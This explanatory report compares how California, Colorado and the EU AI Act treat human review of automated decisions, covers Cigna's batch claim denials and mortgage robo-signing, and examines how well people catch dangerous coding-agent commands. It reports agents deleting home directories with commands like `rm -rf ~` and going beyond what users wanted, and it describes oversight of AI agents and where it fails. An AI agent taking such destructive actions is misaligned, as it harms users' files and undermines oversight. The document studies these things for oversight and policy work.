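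Commenters also asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to exempt "search term software" that recruiters use to narrow a pool of applicants by keyword. The agency refused, reasoning that the rules should apply if a business used such software to make a significant decision without human involvement. A simple keyword filter could therefore count as automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) even though a sophisticated AI model with an attentive reviewer might not.

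Critics argued that the new wording treated a process with the "bare minimum" of human involvement as free from risk, even though reviewers may lack expertise and tend to rely too much on software. Some said businesses had already used minimal human involvement to get around New York City's law on hiring algorithms. One proposal would have required reviewers to have enough "authority, resources, and time" and to consider the developer's description of how the software reaches its decisions.

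The agency rejected these changes too. It said analysing an output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it, and that a business cannot "self-certify out of coverage". This reading helps applicants, but it appears in a reply to comments and not in the rule, so an employer might dispute it.

The exemption is also hard to check from outside. An employer that considers its manager sufficiently involved doesn't have to send applicants the ADMT notice, so they may never learn that software ranked them. The regulator would probably need a complaint or an investigation to find out what the manager did.

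If the manager only glances at the names, the ranking tool would be ADMT, because the manager has not analysed anything. A manager who reads the 20 applications, understands the scores and can replace candidates is involved in choosing those 20. It is less clear whether that manager is also involved in the 480 rejections, because the three conditions don't specify whether a shortlist is one decision or 500.

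### Colorado's test of influence

Colorado's legislature chose the broader scope that California had abandoned. Its law, SB 26-189, replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official record of the bill, shows that the bill passed by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, and the governor signed it on 14 May 2026. The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Unlike California's rules, it sets no minimum company size.

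Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, ADMT includes software whose output people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The main duties apply if the software "materially influences" a consequential decision, which can concern education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services. This test has two parts:

1. The output is a "non-de minimis" factor in the decision, meaning more than a trivial one.
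2. The output affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending, or by constraining the choice.

Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count. The definition contains no exemption for human review. In the hiring example, the ranking determined which applications the manager would see, so it affected the outcome however carefully the manager read the top 20. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) complained that this threshold is much lower than California's and asked Colorado to tighten it.

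The law excludes software that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. A related exclusion applies only if the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. The law probably wouldn't cover software that listed the 500 applicants alphabetically with a short summary of each, but it probably would if the software added match scores.

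These exclusions depend on the form of the output, which is an imperfect guide to its influence. A summary that omits an applicant's best qualification can do as much damage as a low score. The exclusions also do little to exempt an AI agent with an approval step, because an agent that asks a manager to approve a rejection has made a recommendation, which goes beyond organising information.

### When Colorado presumes influence

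The legislature let the state's attorney general clarify "materially influence" through presumptions and examples. The attorney general's office released draft rules on 11 August 2026, as the law blog Byte Back (2026) reported, and revised them in October. The October draft presumed that an output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision was "consistent with" it. A company could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial information.

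Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter article for recruiters, that the attorney general adopted the final rules on 19 November. As Staney quotes them, the rules presume that a rank, score or recommendation about a person influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". To rebut this presumption, an employer needs evidence of what else the decision-maker looked at, how much time they had and whether they had the authority to disagree.

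Looking at the ranking therefore helps the employer in California, where a reviewer must look at the output before the employer can claim the exemption, but hurts it in Colorado, where looking triggers the presumption that the output mattered. An employer that wanted to satisfy both tests could have the manager read the applications and write down an opinion before comparing it with the ranking. The notes would help show in Colorado that the opinion was independent, and the comparison would count as analysis in California.

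Crenshaw (2026) objected to the October version on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Crenshaw argued that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because it applies even when a trained reviewer reaches the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds, and that it would remove the incentive to conduct human review. Crenshaw proposed deleting the "consistent with the outcome" trigger and relying on factors such as the reviewer's authority, understanding and independent review of the information. This change would have moved Colorado closer to California's test.

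Crenshaw is right that agreement doesn't prove influence, but the employer can rebut the presumption and, like Uber, holds the evidence of how its staff worked. It still has a reason to pay for independent review, which might take the decision outside the law's scope, but much less reason to pay for a token reviewer. The main drawback is that a small employer may find it burdensome to keep records for every applicant.

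Consumer groups wanted stricter rules. EPIC, a privacy organisation, submitted comments with two other groups and testified at the public hearing in October.

### Human review after a rejection in Colorado

Colorado uses human review mainly as a remedy. If covered software materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's role in it. The person can then ask the company to correct inaccurate data and to reconsider the decision through "meaningful human review", as far as commercially reasonable.

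The Colorado General Assembly defined that review in detail. The reviewer must have training and the authority to approve, change or override the decision. They must consider the available relevant primary evidence, which for a job applicant would presumably include the application. They also need enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations, types of input and main factors. The reviewer must also be someone who "does not default to the system output". Crenshaw argues that the law requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override, but this omits the requirements to consider evidence and not to default to the output.

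The August draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), shows that human review before a decision might do little to change a company's duties. In one example, two people review a promotion decision that software recommended, and the employer must still send the unsuccessful employee a disclosure. In another, an employer uses software to pick 10 of 87 applicants for interview and notifies the other 77. The draft also required companies to describe the human reviewers' role. The department later revised the draft, but these examples fit the statute's definition.

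The employer with 500 applicants could therefore owe 480 explanations. If all 480 people asked for a review and each review took ten minutes, the manager would need 80 hours, or two working weeks. The employer would almost certainly argue that spending this much time on reviews was not commercially reasonable.

Review on request also happens after the decision, too late to serve as an approval step. That may be tolerable in hiring, where the employer can still interview a wrongly rejected applicant if the job is open, but it would be a poor safeguard for an irreversible bank transfer.

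Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, so applicants can't sue under it. Until 2030, companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before facing enforcement. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Courts may therefore take years to decide what evidence rebuts the presumption.

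### The EU's duty of oversight

The EU AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use of AI, including software intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

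These requirements resemble California's three conditions, but a manager who meets them only helps the employer comply with one of its duties, and the ranking tool remains high-risk.

Article 14 requires human approval of each match in remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, but does not generally require this for other systems' outputs. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The system is still classed as high-risk even with this approval step.

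Article 6(3) does allow some systems in the listed areas to escape high-risk status. They must pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision, a phrase that also appears in Colorado's law. The exemption covers systems that:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a common format;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
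- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption for preparatory tasks, and ranking applicants by their likely performance normally counts as profiling. An employer therefore normally could not claim the exemption by describing its ranking as preparation for the manager's choice, even if the manager reviewed the ranking.

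Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU has delayed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. For most of 2027, the employer will have to consider the California and Colorado rules but not Article 14.

### Fitting general-purpose agents into the AI Act

A tool sold for ranking applicants is easy to classify because its provider has stated what it is for. An AI agent is harder to classify because it may rank applicants and also book flights. Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid high-risk status by stating another purpose for its agent, or whether authorities may consider how people actually use it.

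Draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026 would limit this way of avoiding the rules. They treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if those materials indicated that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. Colorado's law is more lenient towards chatbots that answer questions or make recommendations. They fall outside its definition of ADMT if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and an acceptable-use policy prohibits such use.

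An employer might also adapt a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants on its own. Under an amended article of the AI Act, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. The original provider must then help with documentation, known failures and access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. The employer would take on a provider's responsibilities whether or not its manager approved the shortlist.

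Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act's oversight rules suit agents, which companies buy because they can work largely without people. They also argue that the Act rests on an unstated assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is in use. Their main example is a vending machine that Anthropic's model Claude ran at a loss in the company's office. Anthropic repeated the experiment with better models and more oversight, including a second AI agent as "CEO", and results in its own offices improved substantially. But at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

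The sums were trivial, but the oversight that seemed to work in one office failed in another. A provider that tests an agent's oversight features before selling it may therefore learn little about how they will work for a particular customer. The overseer in this experiment was software, whereas Article 14 requires human oversight.

### The same shortlist under three laws

The table shows how much the manager's conduct affects the ranking tool's legal status, assuming that the employer is large enough for California's rules to cover it and that the EU's high-risk duties have started to apply.

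| What the manager does | California | Colorado | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms the top 20 without reading the applications | ADMT rules apply | Main duties apply | High-risk, and oversight is probably inadequate |
| Reads the 20 applications, understands the scores and can change the list | Probably exempt for the 20, unclear for the 480 | Main duties apply, because the ranking decided whom the manager considered | High-risk, with better oversight |
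| Reads all 500 applications and records an opinion before analysing the ranking | Exempt, if the manager can also change the outcome | Employer may be able to rebut the presumption | High-risk, with better oversight |

California's rules are the easiest to avoid. If reading 20 applications is enough, the employer avoids the ADMT rules and still saves most of the manager's time. For the employer to have a good chance of avoiding Colorado's main duties, the manager might have to read all 500, and the employer would then gain little from the software. Under the AI Act, reading more applications doesn't change the tool's status, so the employer's only reasons to review carefully are enforcement of the oversight duty and its own interest in hiring well.

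Under all three laws, human review also matters only if the decision concerns a covered subject. One commenter in California worried that the rules would cover AI agents that automate routine business functions. The California Privacy Protection Agency replied that they would apply only if a business used an agent as automated decision-making technology to make a significant decision about a consumer. Software that pays corporate suppliers would normally fall outside the California, Colorado and EU provisions on human review, whether or not a clerk approves the payments.

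Even some serious decisions about individuals fall outside these laws. Colorado's law covers work only where it creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, and it excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. A ride-hailing company that automatically suspended a self-employed driver for suspected fraud, as Uber did in Europe, could argue on both grounds that Colorado's law did not apply.

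## Mass sign-off in health insurance and mortgage foreclosure

An employer that uses software to rank job applicants saves time if its manager only glances at the list. Companies in two older industries had the same incentive on a larger scale. US health insurers needed a doctor's decision to reject many claims, and mortgage companies needed a sworn statement to repossess many homes, so both gained if the person signing worked fast.

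### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

In many US states, a company doctor must review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators expect these doctors, known as medical directors, to examine the patient's records and use their expertise. In March 2023, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, described how one of the country's largest insurers skipped most of this work. Its system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), worked like this, according to internal documents and former employees:

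1. Cigna listed certain tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which it would pay for each.
2. After treating a patient, a doctor sent Cigna a bill with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis.
3. Software compared the codes with the list. If they matched, Cigna paid automatically.
4. If they didn't match, the software passed the claim to a medical director for denial.
5. The medical director signed denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to do 50.
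6. The patient received a letter signed by the medical director and could appeal.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, got such a letter about a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test had confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna called it medically unnecessary. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the file and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

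The savings depended on keeping the review short. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, screened by a nurse and reviewed by a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would reject more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denial, less than a proper review would have cost, so Cigna would have had no financial reason to add the test if a doctor had read each file.

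### What 1.2 seconds can prove

ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The numbers came from internal spreadsheets that tracked how many cases each doctor handled and how fast. Former Cigna doctors confirmed that the case counts represented denials. Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers, and it later told a court that the 1.2-second figure was inaccurate. The patients who sued Cigna took the figure from the article, so its appearance in court papers is not independent confirmation.

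The number of denials is consistent with Cigna's own statistics. Cigna says in an undated statement that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and that the denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. If the 300,000 denials were the other 6%, PxDx handled about five million claims in those two months, out of more than 30 million in total. The total would be about ten claims a year for each of the 18 million people in Cigna's plans, which is plausible.

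The conclusion doesn't depend on the average time per claim, which is harder to confirm. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if this doctor had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, each claim would have received an average of less than ten seconds. The number of denials is also harder to manipulate than a record of screen time, which a reviewer could inflate by leaving a file open.

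A short review time is strong evidence that nobody read the file, but a longer one only weakly suggests that somebody did. Review time also doesn't show whether the decisions were wrong. A doctor can see in moments that a claim for a chemical peel has no medical diagnosis attached, and Cigna's best defence is that its doctors had little left to decide.

### Cigna's defence

Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx covered only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said the review took place after treatment, so it denied payment, not care, and doctors in Cigna's network were not supposed to bill patients for the difference. In its undated statement, Cigna adds that savings go to its clients, such as employers, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. ProPublica noted in a follow-up that Cigna had not provided evidence of how much of the savings it passed on.

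Cigna described the doctors' work in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions. It said medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and approved a denial if they agreed with it. It said they could work quickly because the policies already reflected the medical evidence.

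On this view, doctors exercised most of their judgement when they wrote the policy, and the later signature only applied it. This arrangement resembles a standing approval with a batch approval on top. It works for claims that the doctors foresaw when they wrote the policy. Van Terheyden's test was meant to find out whether he had the condition that would have justified the test, and a reviewer needed his file to see that.

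Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, contradicts the company's account. He told ProPublica that PxDx claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

Appeals could correct wrong denials, but few patients appeal. Cigna expected patients to appeal only 5% of PxDx denials. Rogin reported for PBS that, across the insurers covered by federal data, customers appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021.

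### "Pushes the button"

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and a California statute allows only a licensed physician or a competent licensed professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna answered that it had complied because doctors signed the denials.

Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plans' wording clearly ruled out Cigna's reading, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He reached this conclusion even on the assumption that Cigna was entitled to the most deferential standard for interpreting the plans. On the California statute, he added that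 doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

In the autodialer cases, courts had counted a similar click as human intervention. Much of the difference comes from the wording of the rules. Under telephone law, the question was whether a machine dialled automatically, while Cigna's plans and the California statute specified who had to make the decision. A court has a stronger basis for rejecting a cursory click when the law says who must decide than when it only requires a human act.

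The ruling came early in the case, when the judge had to assume the patients' account was true. He dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. He also found three of the six patients could not sue over PxDx, because Cigna's evidence showed that the company had not used the system on their claims. Cigna (2025) has since admitted in its formal answer that it used PxDx to determine medical necessity, but it denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

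By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed that the patients ask for class-action status by 29 October 2026, with briefing to continue until March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. No court has yet established how Cigna's doctors reviewed claims.

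### Robo-signing and the oath

Mortgage companies got into trouble sooner because their employees signed under oath. After the US housing crash, lenders foreclosed on huge numbers of homes, and in 23 states and other jurisdictions they had to go through a court to do it. Judges routinely decided these cases on paper, relying on an affidavit in which an employee swore from personal knowledge that the lender held the mortgage and the borrower was behind on payments.

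Jeffrey Stephan led a foreclosure team at GMAC Mortgage, later renamed Ally Financial. He testified that he signed 400 affidavits a day and up to 10,000 a month without checking the supporting documents, according to *Ally Financial, Incorporated Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (Buck, 2012), a report by the US housing department's inspector general. Signing 400 affidavits in an eight-hour day leaves 72 seconds for each, which is far longer than Cigna's doctors reportedly took but still too short to check a loan file.

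*A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (Anderson, 2012) found Ally's practice, which became known as "robo-signing", at all five of the largest companies handling government-insured mortgages. Most signers at Wells Fargo checked only that their own name was spelled correctly. Wells Fargo and Chase gave employees titles such as "vice president" solely so that they could sign. The titles met a formal requirement of rank but gave the employees no other authority.

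Signing without a real review was punishable because the signer swore to something about the review itself, whereas someone who clicks "approve" states only that they approve. Stephan swore in his affidavits that he had personal knowledge of the facts, and his own testimony proved this false. A court did not have to decide how much review would have been enough, or whether the borrower owed the money. Even if Ally was right when it said in October 2010 that it had found no inappropriate foreclosures, the affidavits were still false.

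The affidavits could also be wrong about the loans. In a Maine case against the homeowner Nicole Bradbury, Stephan swore that true copies of the loan documents were attached, but Levy points out in *Federal National Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury* that an agreement changing the loan was missing. Anderson found that Bank of America and Chase sometimes stated debts that were unsupported or miscalculated.

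The penalties varied widely:

- In Bradbury's case, the trial court found that the affidavit had been a bad-faith submission, dismissed the foreclosure and awarded her legal costs. Jordan, in the Portland Press Herald, put these at nearly $24,000 and says GMAC had to pay, whereas Justia's *Federal Nat'l Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury*, a case summary, names the loan's owner, Fannie Mae. The lender could start again with proper documents.
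- The five mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states in 2012. It covered foreclosure violations more broadly, and more than $20 billion of it consisted of relief for borrowers, such as reduced debts. The companies also had to train their signers and ensure that they reviewed reliable evidence before swearing to anything.
- Lorraine Brown, who ran the document company DocX, received a five-year prison sentence. Her staff had forged signatures on more than a million mortgage documents, and some temporary workers signed thousands a day, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Executive at Florida-Based Lender Processing Services Inc. Sentenced to Five Years*. This was fraud and forgery, which goes well beyond signing one's own name unread.

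The oath made punishment possible but did not prevent the practice. A Florida court sanctioned GMAC for the same conduct in 2006, but years later Stephan was still signing thousands of documents a month. Borrowers' lawyers exposed this by questioning him under oath. Maine's highest court nevertheless upheld the trial judge's refusal to hold GMAC in contempt. Justice Levy dissented, arguing that the trial judge should at least have held a hearing and considered a penalty large enough to deter similar conduct.

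### What legislators now require of insurers

Several states have since passed laws on automated denials. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, added detail to the statute at issue in the Cigna case. Arizona's HB 2175 took effect in July 2026. Texas and Maryland passed laws in 2025. The table compares what each of the four states added to existing insurance law.

| Law | Individual review | Independent judgement | Qualifications | Records |
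|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Reviewer must consider the patient's circumstances and, as applicable, medical history | Software must not "supplant" professionals' decisions | Licensed physician or professional competent in the clinical issues | Regulator can inspect the software |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Required explicitly for each denial | Required explicitly; reviewer may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation | Insurer's medical director | Nothing new |
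| Texas SB 815 | Not described, but software may not make a denial "wholly or partly" | Not described | Left to existing law | Regulator can audit use of the software |
| Maryland HB 820 | Software must take account of the individual patient | Software must not replace the professional's role | Left to existing law | Regulator can inspect the software; insurers report whether they used it in denials |

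Arizona's wording addresses batch signing most directly, since a doctor who signs 50 denials at once has not reviewed each one individually. California's specifies what the doctor must consider, which would be difficult to do without the patient's file. An insurer could still argue, as Cigna did, that a doctor's click makes the denial the doctor's own, even under the Texas ban, which sounds the strictest.

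California's law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its code-matching program isn't an algorithm. Arizona's law avoids this dispute by regulating the doctor's conduct without mentioning AI.

None of the four laws sets a minimum time per review or requires insurers to record how long each one took. Regulators would therefore have to request the kind of spreadsheet that ProPublica obtained from inside Cigna. Many employers pay their workers' medical costs themselves and hire an insurer only to process claims. Federal law governs those plans and generally exempts them from state insurance rules.

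The laws restrict denials but let insurers approve claims by software, which limits reviews to the decisions that can hurt a patient. By Cigna's figures, only 6% of PxDx claims would need a doctor's review.

### Who takes the blame

Signing off on a decision can also make a person the one blamed if it is bad. M. C. Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the nearest human operator can likewise absorb blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of its examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although automation had left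 them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

Cigna's medical directors were in a similar position. Executives chose the list of procedures, software selected the claims, and the company sent each doctor a monthly scorecard of cases handled. But the doctors' names were on the letters, and ProPublica published four of them. Cigna's legal defence also depends on the doctors having made the decisions. So far, though, the legal risk has stayed with the company, because the patients sued Cigna and the judge did not accept that a doctor's signature made the software's decision the doctor's own.

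The opposing view is that personal liability makes reviewers careful. People who could lose a licence or go to prison over a false statement have a reason to read before they sign, and a company that can't find willing signers has to slow down. The threat of punishment might also counter automation bias.

The foreclosure cases give this view only limited support. Robo-signers signed even though they already risked punishment for false oaths. When investigators tried to question 18 Ally employees, the employees' lawyers invoked the constitutional right against self-incrimination, so the risk became real to them only after they had signed. Two Bank of America employees testified that they had raised concerns about how the bank notarised documents and that managers told them to carry on, though one of those managers did not recall this.

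Liability is more likely to be effective when it falls on people who can change the pace of work. Brown could have ended the forgeries at DocX, while a temporary worker there could do little more than quit. If a company expects a clerk to approve 400 supplier payments in an afternoon, personal liability gives the clerk a good reason to read each invoice but no extra time to do it.

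## How well people review a coding agent's requests for approval

A programmer using a coding agent (software that writes and runs code on request) has better conditions for review than Cigna's doctors or the robo-signers, who worked at a pace that suited their employers. Usually nobody sets a quota of approvals, and the files at risk are often the programmer's own. Coding agents also request approval so often that researchers can measure how carefully people review the requests. The most important measure for safety is the catch rate, the share of harmful proposed actions that a reviewer blocks.

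### What a permission prompt shows

Until August 2026, the default settings for most Claude Code users required the agent to ask before it changed a file or ran a command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. A permission prompt typically shows the proposed command and a few possible answers, which may include an option not to ask again about similar commands.

Suppose a project contains an unwanted folder named "~", and the user asks the agent to delete it. The command `rm -rf ./~` deletes only that folder. The command `rm -rf ~` deletes the user's entire home directory, because the computer treats a tilde on its own as shorthand for that directory. The destructive command is shorter and looks simpler. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, describes an agent that tried to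 delete a file named "~" and wiped the home directory instead.

A user who knows what a tilde means can catch that mistake by reading the prompt. But careful reading isn't enough for a command like `python3 setup.py`, which runs a script whose contents the prompt doesn't show. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes the leftovers of an earlier build and rebuilds the program. What it deletes depends on the project's files, so the same command can be harmless in one folder and destructive in another. Other commands are hard to read because they are long. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt from OpenAI's Codex in which the agent proposed a chain of four instructions to carry out the user's request to replace one word in a file.

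To answer an approval request well, the user has to work out what the command will do on this computer, whether that falls within the task they set, and how hard it would be to undo. In 31 of the 290 reports, prompts with too little information contributed to the problem. That count doesn't measure how often prompts fail, since people rarely post about prompts that worked.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

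Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports an experiment that measured how often people catch a dangerous command. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked in a coding environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

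Anthropic also ran the same commands through its automated check, which can replace the human approver. The company published the totals and the two figures for cases where the person and the check disagreed. The other two figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
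| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

The testers also added little as a backup for the software check. They blocked six of the 116 commands it allowed, or about 5%. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The software's blocking rate stayed flat. The testers' decline looks like approval fatigue, which can explain only a small part of their misses because they missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

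### What the design can and cannot support

One strength of the experiment is that it recorded what people did instead of asking them in a survey. The testers also had no reason to perform well on the prompts in particular. With this many people, chance alone could plausibly shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points.

The experiment's main weakness is that nobody was working on their own project. A tester who approves a dangerous command in a vendor's test environment may have read it and decided that nothing there was worth protecting. Programmers with their own files at risk might do better, but the experiment can't show how much better.

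Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the result could mean that everyone catches about one dangerous command in seven, or that a seventh of people catch nearly all of them and the rest catch none. In the second case, an employer could solve much of the problem by choosing its reviewers well. Seeing only one command each also means that different testers produced the early and late figures in the decline from 17% to 5%. If people who click quickly reached their fiftieth prompt more often, part of the decline would be due to the larger share of fast clickers among the later testers.

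Anthropic had an interest in the results, which it published in the same announcement that made the automated check the default for most users. The software developer Simon Willison reports that an Anthropic product lead said at a public event the month before that the main risks with the check were "far lower than the average human reviewer". The announcement doesn't list the planted commands. If they resembled the examples Anthropic used to develop the check, the 89% would overstate how well it works. The human figure is less open to this suspicion because an outside vendor recorded the answers, though a harder set of commands would have lowered it too.

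An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports a worse result for the software. The check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. The experiment has no matching figure for how often the testers refused harmless commands, and a catch rate means little without one, since a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%. The earlier post also calls the check "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes systems, and the August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The 13.6% figure measures typical clicking by people with little at stake, rather than careful review.

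### Why approval rates don't measure attention

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. An earlier post put the figure at 93%. Either rate could reflect rubber-stamping or excellent review. If 10 in 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests, and someone who never looks approves 100%. Users who approve 97% would then be refusing more than they should. Ordinary refusals, such as those from users who have changed their minds about the task, would easily hide the one-point difference between perfect review and no review.

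Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, which is good evidence that they don't approve everything. A plan comes at a natural pause and describes the work in ordinary language, and users usually have an opinion about what they want built. But people can reject a plan because they dislike the approach, without judging its safety, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice one destructive step in an otherwise attractive plan.

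Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action scoring 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level the company tested.

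Because these were real projects, this comparison partly addresses the objection that the testers had nothing to lose. But users chose between manual approval and the automated check, so the two groups may have done different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in one group, the percentages will differ even when the amount of harm doesn't.

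### How many harmful actions get through

A simple formula connects the catch rate with the harm that results:

harmful actions that pass = requests × harmful share × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 of them (1%) are harmful. At the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, about 8.6 harmful requests would get through. At the software's rate of 89%, about 1.1 would. If a person with the testers' catch rate also reviewed everything the software allowed, the number would fall only to about 1.0.

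Regular breaks that kept these reviewers fresh would prevent about one harmful action in ten. At the late-session rate of 5%, 9.5 of the 10 harmful actions pass, compared with 8.3 at the early-session rate of 17%.

Showing reviewers fewer requests doesn't reduce the number of harmful actions they approve unless they also review the remaining requests more carefully. If a filter removes 900 harmless requests out of 1,000, the remaining 100 still include the same 10 harmful ones. A safer agent helps even if reviewers don't improve, since halving the share of requests that are harmful halves the number of harmful actions approved. The formula counts deleting a scratch file and deleting a customer database as one harmful action each, and it leaves out the downside of refusing harmless requests.

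The flagged sessions also allow a rough check on the experiment. If the testers' and the software's catch rates applied to real work, about eight times as many harmful actions should pass under manual approval as under the automated check. In the flagged sessions, serious harm was only 2.6 times as common under manual approval. Real users may be better reviewers than the testers were, or the software may do worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because the sessions were a selected group.

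### Older research on repeated warnings

The decline during a session is consistent with habituation, the weakening response to a repeated signal, which computer security researchers had documented well before coding agents existed. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, combined brain scans and eye tracking with field experiments. Over three weeks, users became much less likely to heed permission warnings. When the warnings kept changing their appearance, the decline was much slower, and most users were still heeding them at the end.

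Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments on how people who are used to ordinary notifications pay less attention to security warnings. This can happen even when they can consciously tell the two apart. Making the warnings look different, or requiring a different action to dismiss them, reduced the effect.

A coding agent's request to list the files in a folder and its request to delete them can appear in the same box, with the same key to approve them. Because harmless requests are far more common, a dangerous one is easy to approve by mistake. Designers could make dangerous requests look different, but the software would first have to recognise them. That is easy for `rm -rf ~`, which deletes the user's home directory, but difficult for `make clean && make`, because its effects depend on the project's makefile.

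### What programmers say about their own reviewing

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee thought reviewing everything defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

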